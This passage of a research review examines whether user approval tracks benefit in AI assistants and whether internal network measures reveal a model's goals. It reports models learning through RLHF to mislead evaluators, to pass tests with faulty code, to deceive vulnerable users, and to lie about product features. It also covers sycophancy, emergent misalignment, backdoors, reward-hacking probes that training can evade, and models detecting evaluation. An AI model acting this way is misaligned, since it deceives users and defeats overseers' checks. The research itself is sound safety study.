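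The main evidence against alarm comes from an experiment that included people who had no AI help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Each person first said which option they leaned towards. Some then talked to a chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their leaning than one that didn't.

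People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with such a chatbot than without one, although 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions had expected it to push people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot apparently gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect without reversing it, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

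These results are compatible with Cheng's. A flattering assistant can leave people better off than having no assistant, but worse off than having an honest one. An improvement over no help therefore doesn't show that regret is small.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also qualifies the finding that people don't want extra flattery. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood may be a benefit in itself, but most people would expect a rating of advice to measure how useful the advice is.

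### Training on what people approve of

Two experiments from 2024 tested what happens when models are trained on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on ratings. Training made wrong answers more convincing. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

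Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, so the paper calls the effect unintended sophistry and distinguishes it from deception that researchers deliberately train into a model in experiments. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may not detect unintended sophistry.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a tester who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

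Later studies followed up on both experiments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behavior. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked approval and benefit separately during training. Their chatbots advised simulated customers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbots could see which products had the feature.

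Liang and colleagues scored the true utility of each conversation as follows:

- −1 if the customer bought something without the required feature
- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the customer bought a suitable one.

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked.

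### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

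Before release, automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

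OpenAI then monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The test with early users measured approval, so it couldn't reveal that approval no longer matched benefit to users. User feedback did help expose the problem after the full release, when far more people were using the model. OpenAI didn't report a measurement of how much harm the update did, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can pass a test of user approval even when its developers consider it bad for users, but it doesn't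 establish how much approval and benefit differed.

### Ratings made later

People may approve of bad advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out. Developers could ask them to rate it again once they know, but waiting for real outcomes is slow, and some outcomes are dangerous. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what would happen after the conversation, then collected ratings from simulated customers who had seen the result.

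This changes the chatbot's incentive to lie. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the lie gets the better rating. Once the customer has seen the simulated delivery, the lie is worth −1, so the honest answer gets the better rating.

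The simulation can be imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence it. If it wrongly shows a suitable television 20% of the time, the lie is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. If it were wrong more than half the time, it would reward the lie again.

Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of training with 200 people, who rated a chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

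| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer could not have used them to tell which chatbot was better. By the true measure, people who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The remedy worked well here, but a shopping task has a simple outcome that arrives soon, unlike advice about a career or a marriage.

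*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

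Approval fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent messages Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, and most of those users showed no regret. A later rating helps only if people find out something went wrong. If the assistant has also shaped how they understand the result, waiting longer may not change their opinion.

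Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Higher approval may therefore reflect both who has such conversations and what Claude did.

### Better informed raters and stronger models

People can recognize flattery when asked about it. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots scores more than two standard deviations above those of less sycophantic ones. Most of Bo's students missed the difference, but they hadn't been told to look for it, and their two chatbots were designed to sound alike except when responding to mistakes. Asking raters a more specific question may therefore remove crude flattery from the training signal but leave quiet agreement with errors.

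In one of Cheng's experiments, believing that a reply came from an AI system didn't protect people from its influence. They trusted the reply less than people who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. People who thought their adviser was more objective were influenced more.

Developers can also combine approval with other standards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering advice. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of such advice. This result is better than one would expect from raw thumbs-up data, but the reward model still didn't correct the problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress with another approach, training through debate, but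 with feedback from AI systems instead of people.

It isn't clear whether stronger models widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer ones. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed. Neither result measures how the benefit to users changes with capability. A stronger model can give better information but can also make a false claim more persuasive, and no experiment here separates the two effects.

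### Correctable errors or early warnings

OpenAI treated the GPT-4o update as a failure of its review process. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase with volunteers, and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user tests look good. On this reading, what users approved of was close enough to what benefited them that the error was visible and did limited harm, and the developers reversed it within days. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support this view, because they suggest that users don't reward ever more flattery and that even a sycophantic assistant can improve decisions.

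Others doubt that better testing is enough. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. Cheng and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which flattery increases use and developers then train on the approval of the people who return. They don't expect market forces to fix this, and they call for audits before release.

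Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to a larger, slower failure. They suggest that people working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the assisted work reflects the workers' values less well. Economically and culturally important work might then drift away from what people want without any AI system seizing power. This is a conjecture, and they can't test it with their data on single conversations.

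The size of the measured gap doesn't show which reading is right. Approval and benefit were close in much of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and far apart in Liang's shop, where a small model with about 8 billion parameters left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. The model didn't need to be very intelligent to do this, because it could see the products and the customer couldn't. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because its flattery was obvious to people who weren't relying on the ratings. A similar problem would be harder to correct in work that only the AI system understands well, and there will likely be more such work as models improve.

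## Whether closeness inside the network says anything about outcomes

If users' ratings can't distinguish an assistant that helps them from one that pleases them, the two might still differ inside the network. Researchers can compare two networks' weights (parameter distance) or their activations (representation distance). Shenfeld and colleagues found that both distances predicted forgetting less well than changes in output did, but they might still reveal something about goals.

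### Distance between weights

The usual measure of distance between two models' parameters is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If only two weights differ, by 0.03 and 0.04, the distance is 0.05. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) applies this formula to every matrix changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data. It also calculates the distance for each layer to locate the change.

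Two networks can compute the same thing even when their weights are far apart. Suppose a layer has two units that pass positive numbers through unchanged. One has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. An input of 1 then produces 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 9. Swapping the order of the units doesn't change any output, but it moves the list of weights by about 7.1. Averaging the two versions weight by weight gives a network that outputs 15 for the same input.

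A layer with d units has d! such orderings, and *Model Merging* (2026) multiplies these counts across the hidden layers to get the total for a network. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion orderings. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have further symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lists four classes, ranging from reordering to the invertible changes that Braun and colleagues used.

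Some of this distance comes only from the order of the networks' units, and researchers can try to remove it by reordering one network's units to match the other's. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a conjecture that, after a suitable reordering, one can usually move in a straight line through weight space between two separately trained networks without a significant loss of performance. Even if this is true, networks that perform equally well on a test can still behave differently on some inputs.

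Fine-tuned copies of one model start with their units in the same order, so comparing their weights should be more informative. This comparison still works poorly in an experiment by Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, 2026). Their model turns video clips and text queries into lists of numbers called embeddings, then finds the clip whose embedding best matches the query's. They trained it to distinguish actions by direction, such as pushing a cup from pulling it. When they trained all the language model's weights without safeguards, the share of ordinary searches that ranked the right clip first fell from 58.4% to 50.1%.

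Across 28 variants of the model, ordinary search performance tracked how close the output embeddings stayed to the original model's, not how far the weights moved. Penalizing changes in the embeddings kept performance at 58.4%, while keeping the weights near their starting values preserved less. Since the embeddings are this model's output, the result agrees with Shenfeld's.

### Small updates with wide effects

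A small update can have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning adjusted 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, to change a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on one set of mathematics problems and from 30.0% to 54.5% on another. Averaged over six benchmarks, training the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

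This update contains little information, but it may still move the weights a long way, because each of the 13 numbers scales a fixed pattern of changes that can extend across many matrices. Morris and colleagues both trained and tested the model on mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that a small update can change behavior on unrelated tasks.

Closeness inside the network does give some information about outcomes, as shown by *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

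Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, a common way to make a small update. The adapter adds the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix, instead of adjusting every number in it. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice and asked the model eight harmless questions from the standard test for emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

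The movement of the adapter's weights was a poor guide to the model's misalignment. At one point the weights abruptly changed direction without a corresponding change in misalignment. Rao and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

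*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measures the size of the effect more clearly on the same base model. It reports that 27.7% of answers were broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Nadaf attributes such a wide effect to the training using something the model already contains.

Nadaf had the original model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was the same, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions from different areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

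Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them from the weight updates instead had no effect. These results come from one model, and removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the intervention didn't affect only the broad misalignment.

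Nadaf's account may also help explain the result with 13 parameters. The 26 bytes they occupy can't hold much mathematics, so the update probably helped the model make better use of abilities it already had. If so, the effect of an update depends less on its size than on which abilities it activates.

### What two networks encode

Representation distance should come closer to what matters, since it compares what the networks compute from an input. One standard measure, representational similarity analysis, avoids the problem of matching units:

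1. Feed the same inputs to both networks.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

Suppose two networks take the three reports from the earlier example as inputs. One has a unit for approval and a unit for benefit, so it encodes the honest report as (8, 8), the poor one as (3, 3) and the persuasive false one as (9, −5). The other encodes only approval.

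| Pair of reports | Distance, approval and benefit | Distance, approval alone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and poor | 7.1 | 5 |
| Honest and false | 13.0 | 1 |
| Poor and false | 10.0 | 6 |

The correlation is −0.76, so the networks are very dissimilar. If we replace the false report with an ordinary one that scores 5 on both counts, the correlation rises to 1. Representation distance, like behavioral distance, depends on the inputs, and a sample of ordinary inputs can hide the difference between the networks.

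Suppose two assistants both encode approval and benefit. Their similarity is 1 on any set of inputs. But if one assistant chooses the report with the highest approval and the other the report with the highest benefit, the user gets −5 from one and 8 from the other. The difference comes from how each network uses its activations, and comparing the activations at this layer can't reveal it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for networks that do a task with right answers. As the similarity of their representations approached its maximum, the chance that the networks performed almost equally well approached certainty. But networks with quite dissimilar representations often performed equally well too, so equal performance did not imply similar representations.

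The choice of measure also matters. Some researchers fit a linear formula that predicts one network's activations from another's, and treat a good fit as a sign that the networks work alike. Braun and colleagues found that the fit depended mainly on how much information each representation kept beyond what its task required. The activations of a network that kept a lot of extra information could be used to predict those of a network that kept only what the task required, but prediction in the opposite direction was poor, even when both networks computed the same function.

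Distances within a single network can predict where bad behavior will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts from real conversations lay from the average training example in the original model's activations. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had another model score its answers for evilness. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

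The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. In three of the four datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also lay closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation. A designer who suspects that some training data is harmful could still use these distances to decide what to test first, but the distances don't show whether the data is harmful.

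### Human concepts and human values

Wentworth worried that networks might not divide up the world as people do, but recent work on language models gives some grounds for optimism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what made them fire and what they added to the output. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In companion work, the researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

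So at least some of a network's parts match concepts that people can name. But harmful text is a fairly easy case, since people have written a great deal about what counts as harmful. These results don't cover whether a network has a concept of benefit that stays accurate when a reader is misled but pleased, which is harder to check.

Human-like representations may also help a system make fewer mistakes while it learns values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) studied agents that repeatedly chose among actions described in words and received rewards based on human judgments of those actions. The study covered ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Agents explored more safely and generalized better when their sense of which actions were similar matched people's. For example, an agent that has learned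 not to read a friend's diary can avoid reading the friend's email without trying it, if it represents the two acts as similar.

But the rewards in these experiments came from people's judgments. A more human-like agent would learn those judgments faster, including any mistakes in them. Human-like representations are therefore relevant to Grace's question of how accurately a system learns from its data, but not to Turner's question of whether the data concerns the right thing.

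### Equal scores and different generalization

Internal differences matter for outcomes if models that perform similarly on ordinary tests behave differently elsewhere. Early evidence came from image models. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues in which two pretraining methods gave similar performance on some datasets but could transfer poorly to others.

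In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might therefore treat two models as equally risky when they fail in different ways.

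Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge are a sharper example. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to do badly on questions about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it hidden inside can get the same low score, but only the second could use the knowledge again if something restored access to it.

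Models with similar training results don't always behave very differently elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a version of the model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. The pretrained model and the data seemed to determine much of how the training generalized, as they did in Li's experiments.

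The apparent purpose of the training data may also affect what a model learns. Betley and colleagues found that broad misalignment largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Nadaf's smaller-scale replication did not reproduce this difference in free-form answers. Models trained on the educational version misbehaved 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the ordinary version. The effect of context is therefore less certain than the original result suggested.

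### Telling a goal about benefit from a goal about approval

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback based only on behavior can't guarantee an honest system. That theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the network, so such evidence could in principle distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior in training.

A direct test would use cases where approval and benefit differ, such as the persuasive false report. Researchers would find the activations that track each quantity, then suppress one at a time and see whether the assistant's choice changed. If it stopped choosing the false report only when they suppressed its estimate of approval, it would probably be pursuing approval. Nadaf's experiment has roughly this form, though it concerns reckless and careful speakers. But finding the activations that track benefit requires examples where someone already knows what benefited the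 user, and these are scarce for the same reasons that approval is an attractive proxy.

Code is an easier place to start because researchers can often establish that a program cheats. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. It built probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect the signal while a model works. This suggests that a model can encode the difference between doing a task and satisfying its grader. The result doesn't establish which of the two the model would pursue in a new situation. A flattering assistant might also show no such signal if it encodes pleasing the user as being helpful.

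A probe can also stop working if developers train against it, because it then becomes another proxy under optimization. A model that earns more reward when the probe detects no cheating could learn either not to cheat or to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

Other tools don't require researchers to know what they are looking for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was under evaluation without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings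 with other methods.

This is useful for comparing goals, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Those with access to the descriptions outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But training rewards the descriptions for accurate reconstruction rather than honesty, so a fluent description could still be misleading.

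Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Weight changes can therefore be informative when researchers examine them one neuron at a time, even though their total size is not. The method requires an earlier version of the model, and it would miss a bad goal that both versions shared.

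In both audits, researchers looked for faults that someone had planted. A goal that emerges from ordinary training may be less distinct, and a tool that works on one model may fail on another. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from models trained on different harmful datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it *more* misaligned.

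Nadaf's shared directions seem to contradict this, since they included code. But Nadaf found them by prompting an ordinary model, while the published misaligned models in that study had all been trained on bad advice of some kind. The two results could both hold if bad advice has a common mechanism that doesn't extend to every form of misalignment. An auditor who searched only for that mechanism could miss a model that had learned to pursue approval.

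Anthropic's interpretability team now accepts a more limited aim than fully explaining how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, the team says it will concentrate on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better and now supports monitors that Anthropic uses. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

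Lindsey also says developers may need such tools more as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read.

### What internal distances can rule out

If two networks have the same design and the parameter distance between them is zero, they compute the same thing. At any other distance, researchers can't predict outcomes unless they also know what the changed weights do, because behavior can change a lot when the distance is small and stay identical when it is large.

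Representation distance can rule out somewhat more. If a network encoded nothing about a report except its likely approval, it would represent a false report rated 9 and an honest report rated 9 identically, and it couldn't reliably choose the one that helped the user. So if a system is shown to have no separate information about benefit, it can't reliably pursue benefit when benefit and approval differ. One probe's failure to find that information isn't enough to show this, since the network may encode it in a form the probe can't detect.

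Finding that a network represents what is true and what would help the user doesn't show that it has the intended goal either. An assistant whose goal is approval would also benefit from tracking both, because it could then judge which falsehoods the user is likely to notice.
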